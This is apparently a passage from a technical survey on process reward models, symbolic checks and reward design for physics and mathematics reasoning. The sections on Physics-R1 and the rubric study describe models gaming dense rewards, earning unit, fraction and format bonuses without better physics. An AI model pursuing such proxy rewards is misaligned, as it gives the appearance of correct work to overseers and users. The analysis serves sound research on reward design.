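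Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a stricter procedure for logic problems. They plant an error in a correct chain of reasoning and, for most types of error, keep the example only if a prover confirms that the planted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A test like this would have rejected the momentum step. Chi and Wang also recalculate all the later steps, so the scorer's training examples show how an error carries through a solution.

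But careful labels weren't enough to make that scorer good at mathematics. Training on 20,000 of these logic examples raised a small model's score from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. The training examples probably have to resemble the errors the scorer has to find.

This is a problem for planted errors in general. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that altering correct solutions produces unnatural errors, and that labels from a stronger model only transfer that model's existing knowledge. Both objections apply to the swaps, since GPT-5.2 chooses them and also labels the correct steps. Kamoi and colleagues instead have models solve problems in formal logic and theorem proving, where software can label the models' own mistakes. Zi and colleagues suggest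 replacing GPT-5.2 with random swaps, or with valid steps from the solver's own failed attempts, but report no results for either.

Natural errors can be collected in science too, but the labels are noisier. In *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models solve problems from several sciences, including physics, using code and web searches. A step counts as wrong if its code crashes. If the code runs, the step must pass a test like Math-Shepherd's, in which enough continuations from it reach the known answer. The trained scorer judges tool use without running the tools again, because some scientific software takes minutes per call. Zi and colleagues can run their filter every time because they limit it to 50 milliseconds.

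### Discarding first, scoring second

To solve a new problem, the system uses beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. Zi and colleagues normally keep eight.

1. The solver proposes four next steps for each partial solution, 32 in all.
2. The filter discards the invalid ones.
3. The neural network scores the rest.
4. The search keeps the eight partial solutions with the best cumulative scores and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

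The filter removes any step that fails its checks, however high the step's neural score would be. This is a good rule when the filter is right, but a false alarm permanently removes a correct step.

On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the filter reduced the number of steps the network had to score by 28% and the running time by 22%. Accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 81.0% for a search with a conventional process reward model, and it rose to 83.8% when the researchers used the saved computation for a wider search.

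The text and the table differ on how much wider. The text gives 14 partial solutions and the table gives 11, which is more believable because 8/0.72 is about 11. They also differ on the gain at double the budget, which is 4.5 points in the text and 3.3 in the table.

The filter acts during the search and doesn't change the solver. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) instead uses checks built on 147 templates of physical laws as a training reward.

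### Results on mathematics

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of whether symbolic checks and a learned step scorer together find errors. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Experts marked the first error in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. The columns below run from school problems to olympiad problems.

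| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and scorer | 83.0 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 74.2 |
| Same scorer, no filter | 78.6 | 73.7 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best listed rival | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K's human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The system gains 5.4 points with the filter, but the filter can't be the whole explanation. A filter can only reject more steps, so on its own it should never make the system accept more correct solutions. Yet acceptance of correct solutions rose on all four sets, for example from 80.2% to 84.5% on OlympiadBench. Something else must have changed, perhaps the score below which a step counts as wrong.

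Zi and colleagues also don't explain how they converted ProcessBench's plain-text solutions into the structured format. Their system can fall back on a language model to rewrite free text as records. If they used it here, the filter was checking the model's translation, which may differ from the original solution.

The lead over the best rival is only 0.7 points. The paper marks its result as a statistically significant improvement, but it puts the same mark on the MATH column, where the rival is slightly ahead, so the mark can't refer to a comparison with that rival. The text also gives 69.8 and 68.5 for the two hardest sets, while the table gives 68.9 and 67.3. In a separate comparison, training on formula swaps alone scored 71.2, variable swaps alone 70.9 and an equal mixture 75.4, which is higher than the main result. The mixture probably helps, but the inconsistencies are larger than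 the lead over the rival.

That rival comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which kept a training example only when a language model judge agreed with the results of repeated completions about where the error was. In an earlier comparison, human labels gave the 56.5 in the table, while a judge's labels on more than three times as many examples gave 46.5.

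Scores of 74.2 and 73.5 were not high by October 2026. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured 74.3 for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model with no extra training as a checker. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7. After training on PRM800K, Qwen3-4B reached 83.0, far above the 56.5 that an older model reached with the same source of labels. The newer model writes out its reasoning before judging the steps, which takes more computation than producing a single score but evidently helps a great deal. Nobody has yet shown whether a symbolic filter would still add five points to a checker that strong.

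Zi and colleagues also used the system to choose answers. Over six sets of mathematics problems, a search guided by the filter and scorer averaged 51.5%, against 48.1% for a majority vote over eight solutions. Without the filter, the scorer did no better than voting, at 47.8%. About three quarters of the full system's advantage came from one set, AMC, where it scored 73.5% against 57.5% for the vote. On college mathematics it scored slightly below the vote.

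### Silent failures

If a solver writes a Python program that uses the wrong formula, the program will run without an error and print a wrong answer, which Zi and colleagues call a silent failure. They compared their system with a solver that writes ordinary Python, giving both the same language model and computing budget. The comparison used 200 MATH problems, half of which needed more than four steps.

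| | Python | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short problems | 82% | 88% |
| Correct, long problems | 67% | 78% |
| Silent failures, long problems | 21% | 5% |

There were 100 long problems, so the last row compares 21 silent failures with five, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But correct answers rose by only 11, so some of the silent failures were replaced by failures the user knows about. That is still useful, because the user can try again.

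Zi and colleagues attribute the result to dimensional and structural constraints. Dimensional constraints can't explain much of it, since competition mathematics rarely involves units. The trained scorer may account for much of the result, because a calculation that uses the wrong formula is the type of step that passes the filter. Adding the same scorer to the Python solver would have separated the scorer's effect from that of the constraints.

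### Results on science

For science, the researchers trained the scorer further on 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered solutions in physics and chemistry. The filter improved average accuracy on college- and graduate-level questions by 3.6 points over the scorer alone.

The scorer's training and test problems may overlap. Zi and colleagues took 1,000 "data points" from the physics and chemistry training sets of SciBench, a collection of textbook problems, and also tested on SciBench. But *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists only 291 physics and 269 chemistry textbook problems, and the *scibench* page on Hugging Face has only one set, labelled "train". If the data points came from most of those problems, the scorer had already seen many of the test questions. That wouldn't necessarily inflate the 3.6-point difference, because the comparison uses the scorer both with and without the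 filter, but it would make the overall scores hard to trust.

The gain doesn't support the conclusion Zi and colleagues draw from it, that failures in physical reasoning are mostly structural and dimensional, such as incorrect unit conversions. If removing invalid steps fixes 3.6 questions in 100, most of the remaining wrong answers must have other causes. In *CMPhysBench*, too, far more errors came from misused concepts or models than from units or dimensions.

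The paper and its appendices contain no error analysis by physicists, which could have settled the matter. GPT-5.2 supplied the step labels, and the appendices give only the momentum example to illustrate the scorer's judgement. They also report no separate test of the scorer on steps such as the one about negligible friction, where it has to judge the physics without help from the filter.

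## Symbolic checks as rewards in training

Researchers can also use checks as rewards during training, rather than as filters on a model's steps while it solves a problem, in the hope that the model will make fewer mistakes on its own. The results so far conflict. In one study, extra rewards for units and symbolic form seem to have done more harm than good. In another, a model rewarded for passing physics tests scored 15 points higher than one rewarded only for right answers.

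### Learning from differences within a group

These studies all use group-based reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets a reward r. A program then calculates the solution's advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

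Suppose a model attempts the rolling-ball problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Only relative differences count, so adding 0.1 to all eight rewards or doubling them changes nothing. Adding 0.1 to the rewards of both right solutions also has no effect, because the formula rescales the gap between right and wrong solutions. When the answer reward has only two levels, a partial reward matters only if it changes the order of the solutions, including by breaking ties.

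A partial reward mostly breaks ties between wrong solutions. This is useful if the bonus goes to solutions with better physics, but a bonus for solutions that merely look better teaches the model to produce more of them.

### Bonuses for units and fractions

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared a plain answer reward with a "dense" reward that adds four terms. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reads images as well as text and was trained on 2,268 physics problems with 16 solutions to each. The dense reward is the sum of the following terms, capped at 1.

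| Term | Reward | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The answer matches the key, within 1% for numbers |
| Format | +0.10 | The solution has something in its answer box |
| Dimensions | +0.15 | The program finds at least one unit after a number, and SymPy recognises every unit found |
| Symbolic | +0.20 | The solution has at least one fraction whose top and bottom SymPy can read |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer is over 5% away from the value that balances energy or momentum |

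The reward terms measure less than their names imply. The dimensions term never compares the two sides of an equation, so a solution that equates a length with a time still earns the bonus if SymPy recognises "metres" and "seconds". The symbolic term doesn't test whether a line follows from the one above. The conservation term applies only to problems annotated with energy or momentum values, and it checks the final answer, so it is a second, looser comparison with a known value.

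On a problem without such annotations, the rolling-ball derivation would earn the full 0.45 with any of the five planted errors, as long as the solver boxes an answer in metres per second and writes the ½ in ½mv² as a fraction. A dimensional check should catch error (a), the missing square, but here the solver would lose only the point for the answer.

#### Rewarding the wrong wrong answers

Yang gives an example with eight solutions, four right and four wrong, to a problem whose answer is 19.6 N. The dense advantages below follow from the paper's rewards and differ slightly from its printed values.

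| Solution | Answer | Dense reward | Advantage with answer reward | Advantage with dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right solutions | 19.6 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| Wrong, with units and a fraction | 42.0 | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| Wrong, with a fraction but no units | 42.0 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| Wrong, with units but no fraction | 19.8 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| No answer | none | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

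The right solutions still tie because the cap removes their bonuses. Of the wrong answers, 19.8 results from a small arithmetic slip and just misses the 1% tolerance, while 42.0 is more than twice the right value. Yet training discourages the solution that gives 19.8 more strongly than either solution that gives 42.0, because the one that gives 19.8 contains no fraction.

Yang found that the dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of solution pairs within a group, and that in 87% of those pairs both solutions were wrong. The model could therefore gain reward by improving its formatting without improving its physics.

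#### Results from one training run

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on four benchmarks with open-ended answers, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. PhysOlym-A is a set of 500 olympiad problems that Yang compiled and checked for overlap with the training data.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Dense reward | Answer reward, same seed | Answer reward, range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
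| PhysReason | 23.9 | 23.3 | 32.2 | 32.2–43.4 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 45.3–48.0 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 25.0–28.2 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 30.4–37.0 |

With the same random seed, the answer reward led by 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 points on the first three benchmarks and trailed by 0.7 on PhysUniBench. On multiple-choice problems, the dense reward led by at most 0.6 points.

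Yang trained only one model with the dense reward. Changing the seed moved the answer-reward model's score on PhysReason by 11 points, more than the 8.9-point gap, so a second dense run could score quite differently. All three answer-reward runs beat the dense run on the first three benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring.

The ranking also depends on the judge. When Yang had a second model, Qwen3-32B, judge the same PhysReason answers, the dense model scored higher, 53.5% to 51.9%. It also led on PhysUniBench, 56.1% to 52.5%. Yang did not rescore the dense model's answers on the other two benchmarks. Yang attributes the dense model's lead to its reward, which produced neat, nearly correct answers that a lenient judge accepts. That may be part of the reason, but the second judge also raised the untrained model's PhysReason score by 25 points, compared with 30 for the dense model, so it was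 also lenient with a model that had not been trained with the bonuses.

The experiment also doesn't show which bonus did the damage, if any did. It could be the format term alone or the fraction term alone. The paper's ablation table has rows for adding or removing one term at a time, but Yang left those runs for later work.

Some of the improvement from the answer reward was not in physics. About 92 PhysOlym-A problems went from wrong to right, and Yang read 30 of them. One recurring problem before training was that the model never committed to a boxed answer, which rewarding the boxed answer fixes. Another was a shortcut that gave the wrong answer but was dimensionally consistent, so even a true dimensional check would have passed it. Graduate-level problems in perturbation theory stayed wrong after training.

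### Easy points for units and principles

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) give direct evidence that models collect the easy points in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They trained two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O, on 2,000 physics problems with images. One reward covered only format and the right answer. The other was a rubric that weighted the answer at 0.50, the correct physical principle at 0.15, the correct unit at 0.10, valid reasoning at 0.15 and format at 0.08.

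A language model, GPT-oss 120B, scored everything except format, so the unit term is a model's judgement of the stated unit, not a symbolic check. Unlike Yang's dimensions term, it assesses whether the unit is correct.

The rubric did not help. On 1,000 test problems, Gemma scored 18.3% with the simpler reward and 17.8% with the rubric. Molmo scored 8.5% with the simpler reward and 4.9% with the rubric, which was below the untrained model's 5.7%, although Molmo's scores varied widely across rubric runs.

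Lilienthal and colleagues then tracked each part of the rubric score during training. The models improved on the parts that were easiest to satisfy. On Molmo, the unit score of well-formatted solutions rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and the principle score from 0.80 to 0.90, while the correctness score stayed near 0.06. On Gemma, the unit score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, but the correctness score fell from 0.26 to 0.14.

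This makes sense because these parts are only loosely related to whether the answer is right. Within a group of solutions, the correlation between having the right unit and having the right answer was only 0.24 on Molmo and 0.35 on Gemma. The correlations for principles were 0.26 and 0.42. Those for reasoning were much higher, at 0.64 and 0.72, though this may be partly because the same judge scored both the reasoning and the answer in one call. The small system that Vo and colleagues tested also often gave a wrong answer with the right unit.

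Another experiment in the study suggests that adding an uninformative reward can make accuracy lower than leaving it out. Lilienthal and colleagues also rewarded Molmo for directing its attention to the non-white parts of an image. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 10.7% with only the format and answer rewards, and 11.5% with the attention reward added. When they added random noise to the attention values before scoring them, accuracy fell to between 4.8% and 6.6%.

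The noisy runs also used a stricter rule, under which badly formatted solutions earned nothing for their answers. But runs that used the same rule without noise, and rewarded attention to random regions of the image, still scored 11.4% to 12.1%, so the rule doesn't explain the drop. The noise probably caused it by moving rewards up and down for reasons unrelated to the quality of the solution. A bonus for a readable fraction could have a similar but milder effect.

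### Running a solution against physical laws

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* describes RLAWM, a method whose reward tests much more of the physics. It is intended to address models' tendency to change the problem to suit their working. In one case, a ball slides along a horizontal surface and then up a curved rail in an electric field. The model gave the two ends of the horizontal surface different heights, derived a negative value for v², and then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction.

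RLAWM makes the model write each solution in two parts. The first states the premises: the objects, the constraints, the way of representing the situation, the governing equations and a plan. The second gives the derivation in pseudocode, which is halfway between ordinary language and a program. The total reward is

0.4 × (modelling reward) + 0.4 × (solving reward) + 0.2 × (answer reward).

For the modelling reward, GPT-4o-mini turns the stated premises into three lists: which law applies to which quantity, which variable links two equations, and which assumption each law needs. It does the same for a reference set of premises, and a program measures how much the lists overlap. This method may be more elaborate than necessary, since asking GPT-4o-mini for a score from 1 to 5 instead lowered the final result by only 0.8 points.

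For the solving reward, a small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, and a checker runs it. The reward is the share of the checker's tests that the program passes. Each training problem has its own checker, which a language model builds by filling in templates from a library of 147 physical laws. Building checkers for 1,080 problems cost $5.35. The model that builds the checkers needs a worked solution to determine what to test, so the method doesn't work on problems that nobody has solved.

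#### What the tests can catch

In the problem with the curved rail, the ball enters a quarter circle of radius R at speed √(gR) and leaves it at a height R above the entry point. The electric force has horizontal and vertical components, each equal to mg. The vertical component cancels gravity, and the horizontal component does work mgR on the ball. The ball's kinetic energy as it leaves is therefore ½mv² = ½mgR + mgR, so v = √(3gR).

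One solution listed all these forces correctly but then gave v = √(gR), on the mistaken grounds that the speed stays the same because the vertical forces cancel. The modelling reward can do little to correct this mistake, since the premises are right. A dimensional check would also pass it, because √(gR) has the dimensions of speed.

The simplified checker printed in the paper has three kinds of test.

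- An invariant test compares the gain in kinetic energy with the work done. The wrong solution has a gain of 0 instead of mgR, so it fails.
- A trace test checks that the reported quantities agree with each other. The wrong solution passes, because it calculates the ball's later path correctly from the wrong speed.
- A perturbation test raises R by 10%, runs the program again and checks that the speed rises by a factor of √1.1. The wrong solution passes this too, because √(gR) and √(3gR) grow in the same proportion.

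Only the test that includes a physical law detects the error. The perturbation test, like the pendulum check, can't detect a wrong constant factor.

#### Results on physics problems

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. PhysReason has several questions per problem, and the score is the average share of each problem's questions that the model answered correctly. PHYSICS is a set of university-level problems.

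| Training reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| Answer only | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| Score from a language model judge | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| Answer and modelling | 44.0% | 25.1% |
| Answer and solving | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| All three | 47.9% | 29.0% |

On PhysReason, the full reward beat the answer reward by 15.1 points. The gap was 14.4 points for a smaller Qwen model and 8.1 for Gemma-3-12B. With two other random seeds, the 8B model scored 47.3% and 49.1%, so a lucky training run doesn't explain the result.

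The PhysReason test set has only 120 problems, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The gap between the modelling and solving rewards is one or two problems. The gain was also smaller on problems labelled difficult (6.4 points) than on easy ones (18.5 points).

The model with the full reward kept its advantage as the researchers allowed more attempts per problem, up to 100, and counted the best one. The answer-only model eventually fell below the untrained model, which suggests that its training had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

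#### False alarms and false passes

The checker rarely penalised solutions that had a correct answer and code that ran successfully. Of these, 89.7% got full marks for solving, 5.4% got part marks and 4.9% got zero. Across all solutions in training, 19.4% scored zero for solving, mostly because the code crashed or its variable names didn't match the ones the checker required.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* also gives a false-positive rate of 15.8%, but the error analysis in Appendix N doesn't state what this is a percentage of. It could be the share of wrong solutions that pass or the share of passing solutions that are wrong, and these could be very different numbers of solutions.

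Both rates are measured against the final answer, so they can't show how many solutions pass the tests and reach the right answer through a bad step.

The paper gives an example of each kind of error. In the false alarm, a solution to a gas-cycle problem uses the first law of thermodynamics in the form ΔU = Q + W, where W is the work done on the gas. The checker uses ΔU = Q − W, where W is the work done by the gas. Both forms are correct, but they give W opposite signs, so the solution failed four of its nine tests and scored 0.56 for solving.

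In the false pass, a solution to a circuit problem correctly calculates two frequencies that differ by R/L, where R is the resistance and L the inductance, but its final answer gives the difference as R/(2L). Every test passes because the checker tests the calculated value and not the written formula. An ordinary algebra check would have caught the error, but in RLAWM only the answer reward can penalise it.

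#### How much of the gain comes from the reward

The 15.1-point gain may not come from the reward alone, because the models also trained on different data. Before reinforcement learning, every model learned to imitate worked solutions. The answer-only model imitated the original solutions, while the RLAWM model imitated versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten into premises and pseudocode. A fair comparison would train an answer-only model on the rewritten solutions, but the paper doesn't include one.

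The nearest substitute is a reward from a language model judge with access to the reference solution. With this reward, the 8B model scored 33.2% after training it to imitate the original solutions and 32.9% after training it to imitate the rewritten ones, so restructuring the data did not improve the score.

Without the imitation stage, the full reward gave 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for the judge. That 5.9-point gain must come from the reward, because neither model had seen the rewritten solutions. Imitating those solutions added another 10.6 points to the RLAWM model's score. Perhaps a model has to write clean pseudocode before it can get much reward for solving problems, in which case the improvement depends on both the reward and the data.

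One test compares the full reward with the answer reward without any imitation stage. After training on physics, the RLAWM model solved 17 of the 30 mathematics problems in the 2026 AIME, and the answer-only model solved 14. The difference is encouraging but too small to establish which reward is better.

### Why the two studies disagree about dense rewards

The simplest explanation is that the rewards measure different things. In *Physics-R1*, a wrong solution gets a bonus for a readable unit or fraction, which is almost no evidence that its physics is nearly right. In RLAWM, a wrong solution gets a higher reward if more of its quantities obey the laws that apply to that problem, so the better of two wrong solutions is much more likely to rank first. Some of RLAWM's tests may still reward form by checking only that a required variable exists, but its reward depends mostly on physical relations.

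The answer reward also failed to distinguish between solutions more often in RLAWM. In 29.9% of its groups, all eight solutions got the same answer reward, so the model would have learned nothing from them. Adding the checker cut this share to 9.3%. By contrast, Yang removed the problems that the model always or never solved (about 22% of the total), which are the ones where a partial reward can add the most.

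Giving a learning signal in more groups does not help if the signal teaches the wrong things. Lilienthal and colleagues calculated that, for Molmo, rewarding correctness alone would give a signal in 28% of groups, compared with 89% for their full rubric, but the rubric made the model worse.

The studies found the opposite of what the reward weights might suggest. In *Physics-R1*, a wrong answer can score at most 0.45, so it never outranks a right one. In RLAWM, a solution with a wrong answer can score 0.8 if it passes everything else, while a right answer with unusable code and poor premises may score little more than 0.2. RLAWM relies far more heavily on its checks, which would be dangerous if they were as easy to satisfy as Yang's. This approach seems to have worked because the checks were mostly reliable.

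The two studies' scores can't settle the question directly. Both use PhysReason, but Yang tested on all 1,200 problems and required every part of a problem to be right, while the RLAWM study tested on 120 and gave partial credit. They also used different starting models and judges. A more useful experiment would test both dense rewards in the same training setup, with several seeds for each.

None of these studies describes a reward for dimensional consistency itself. *Physics-R1* is evidence only against rewarding the presence of units. A reward for dimensionally consistent equations would be harder to game, although a model could still satisfy it by writing fewer equations or only trivial ones that are sure to balance.

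### Generating training problems with code

Rewarding correct answers in training requires problems with known answers, and executable code can supply more of them. In *Infinite Problem Generator*, Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar (2026) expanded 165 textbook problems into 1,335 new problems in classical mechanics. Their library stores each formula, such as v = u + at, as a Python function. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chooses a few formulas, writes a problem that needs them, and writes a program that calls the functions to calculate the answer.

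A new problem has to pass three tests: the program runs without an error, the result is a finite number, and its sign and size are plausible. Sharan and colleagues say that this process ensures consistent units, but none of the three tests compares units or dimensions. The system records a unit for each variable, but if the program passes a speed to a function that expects a time, Python will multiply the numbers without raising an error. Running the same program with a library such as Pint would catch that mistake.

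Even a full unit check would miss a formula that doesn't fit the problem, such as the frictionless-sliding formula applied to the rolling ball. The program would return 3.70 m/s, a finite, positive and plausible value, instead of the correct 3.13 m/s. The wrong value would then become the answer key, and training on it would penalize correct solutions.

Another language model, Gemini 3, checked for errors that the three tests had missed. It classified more than 99% of problems with two or three formulas as valid, although about 12% of them contained information that the solution doesn't need. In problems with four to six formulas, roughly 4% to 15% had faults, such as a program that calculates the right intermediate values but not the requested quantity. Sharan and colleagues also warn that random values can produce absurd situations, such as a car accelerating at 20 times g.

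The system takes a lot of compute, with 22 to 122 calls to the language model for each accepted problem. Sharan and colleagues don't report training a model on these problems, so it isn't known whether they improve physics reasoning or how much harm the faulty ones would do.

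## How the checks compare with expert step grading

Physicists grading a derivation give credit for things that unit, limit and algebra checks don't test, such as choosing the right forces. How well a check predicts their marks therefore depends on what they give marks for.

Agreement with expert grading also depends on the kind of automatic grader. Symbolic checks test units, limits or algebra and need no reference solution. Formula matching compares the solver's formulas with a reference. A language-model judge reads the solution and assigns marks, much as a person would. Most of the agreement figures below are for language-model judges and don't apply to symbolic checks.

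### An olympiad marking scheme

A child pulls a sled of mass m at constant speed up a snowy slope of angle α. The rope makes an angle β with the slope, and the coefficient of friction is μ. Which β makes the pull P smallest, and how large is P then? The problem comes from the German Physics Olympiad, and its official marking scheme appears in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*. The pull is

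P = mg(sin α + μ cos α)/(cos β + μ sin β),

which is smallest when tan β = μ. The right-hand column below adds what a symbolic check could test.

| What earns marks | Marks | Possible symbolic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the forces: weight, friction, rope pull and the normal force N from the ground | 0.5 | none, since there is no equation yet |
| Balancing the forces along the slope and at right angles to it | 1.0 | dimensions |
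| Writing friction as μN | 0.5 | dimensions |
| Formula for P | 1.0 | dimensions, algebra, limits |
| Best angle | 0.5 | algebra, limits |
| Smallest pull | 0.5 | dimensions, algebra, limits |

Naming the forces shows that the solver can represent the problem. The force balances and the friction law show which concepts the solver chose, and the formulas show that the solver can apply them. Half of the marks are for representation and concepts, where a symbolic check can do little more than compare dimensions.

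Suppose a solver forgets that the rope partly lifts the sled, and takes N to be mg cos α. The pull comes out as mg(sin α + μ cos α)/cos β. An examiner would take off half a mark for the wrong force balance, and perhaps more later. But the dimensions are right, each later algebraic step follows, and the formula is correct for a frictionless slope and for a rope parallel to the slope. The error shows up only in a less obvious case, a vertical rope on flat ground, where the pull should equal the sled's weight, mg, but the formula makes it infinite.

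Examiners also give follow-through credit for a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. A solver who finds the wrong β and uses it consistently gets 0.3 of the 0.5 marks for the smallest pull. An algebra check would pass that step, and an answer key would reject the result.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes marking at University College London in which a correct final value scored zero if it had been forced out of flawed steps. A valid method could still earn full credit if it differed from the mark scheme.

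Examiners don't necessarily give marks for every justification. Another problem from the German olympiad asks how fast the rotors of the helicopter *Ingenuity* must turn for it to take off on Mars. The official solution assumes that the constant relating rotor speed to lift is the same in the thin Martian atmosphere as on Earth, and calls this approximately justified. The ten marks cover the idea that the rotor pushes gas downwards, the force balance and the calculation, with no separate mark for defending that assumption.

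### Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a physicist and a check both judge the same 100 steps, with the following invented results.

| | Physicist: wrong | Physicist: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Check accepts | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected steps that are wrong. Here it is 8/10 = 80%, because two of the ten rejections were false alarms. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the check rejects. Here it is 8/20 = 40%, because twelve of the twenty wrong steps were false passes.

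The check and the physicist agree on 8 + 78 = 86 steps. That sounds good, but a check that accepted everything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If the two verdicts were independent, both would be "wrong" for 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of steps and both would be "right" for 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and κ = (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.46. The check that accepts everything has a κ of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

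When graders give marks on a scale, a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference, so a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Researchers also report the average difference in marks and the rank correlation, which measures whether two graders put the solutions in the same order. The rank correlation can be perfect even if one grader gives every solution ten marks too many.

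### How far physicists agree with each other

An automatic grader can't be expected to agree with physicists more closely than they agree with one another. For PhysElite, Xu and colleagues had a second expert independently grade 400 of the 800 responses that human experts had marked. They reported high agreement between the experts, 0.95, but didn't specify whether this was a share of identical grades, a correlation or something else, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa.

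In the German olympiad study, a graduate student and an experienced teacher scored the same 60 solutions using the official schemes. Their scores differed by an average of 4.5% of the available marks on the sled problem and 15.2% on the helicopter problem. Each average covers only ten solutions, but a larger difference on the helicopter problem makes sense, because it calls for an estimate and examiners have to judge how much of the idea a solver has expressed, while the sled problem has a short list of definite equations.

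Agreement between markers depends even more on the format of the question. For *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), three people at Durham University marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks. All three gave the same mark on 76.7% of the answers. On short physics essays, the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was only 0.05, so they barely agreed about which essays were better.

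A detailed marking scheme can make experts' marks much more consistent. *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which four instructors marked 20 handwritten physics answers. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in marks come from the answers rather than the markers. When the instructors used a general description of each grade, the correlation was 0.88 overall but only 0.28 for answers of middling quality. Using a checklist raised the correlation for middling answers to 0.89. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the apparent agreement between experts comes from a well-written scheme.

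### Matching formulas against a reference

Formula matching always gives the same marks to the same work, but it can miss correct work that uses a different method from the reference solution. For instance, a forces-and-torques solution to the rolling-ball problem may match nothing in an energy-based reference until near the end. A program could store several reference solutions or match only the final answer.

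*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how well matching the final answer predicts an expert's judgment of the whole solution. Eighteen experts labelled 2,530 model-written solutions to college-level problems in mathematics and science. They gave each solution one label for its final answer and another for the whole solution. The second label was positive only if the answer was right and the derivation was sound.

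Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers by fixed rules, matched the whole-solution label for 65.9% of the physics solutions, while the best language-model judges matched the label for 90.0%. These solutions were unusually hard to grade because the researchers kept only those on which a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave conflicting verdicts over eight readings. Both figures would probably be higher on ordinary solutions.

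In one example from the paper, a solver finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr, and writes "4pi", which happens to be the correct area. Math-Verify rejects the answer, as the expert does, but only because it fails to match "4pi" with "4π". A dimensional check would catch the wrong formula if it ran before the solver replaced r with 2, because 2πr is a length, not an area.

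Wang and colleagues collected responses from various models to 2,500 problems, and human annotators judged that 17% of the responses had the right answer but a flawed derivation.

### Language-model judges

A model that reads the derivation can still miss the flaw. Wang and colleagues tested eight models as judges on the solutions with a right answer but a flawed derivation. The best, GPT-OSS-120B, identified 45.9% of them, and the worst, a specialised answer checker, identified 4.7%. The figure for GPT-OSS-120B is partly due to how the solutions were selected, since only those that this model had difficulty judging were kept. These results also leave out the strongest judges in the study.

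Even this imperfect judge was useful in training. Wang and colleagues rewarded one model for right answers only, and another for right answers that GPT-OSS-120B rated as properly derived. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the stricter reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 43.2% to 47.1%. The gains were largest in competition mathematics, but accuracy on SuperGPQA, a test covering many graduate subjects, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

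#### Selecting an olympiad team

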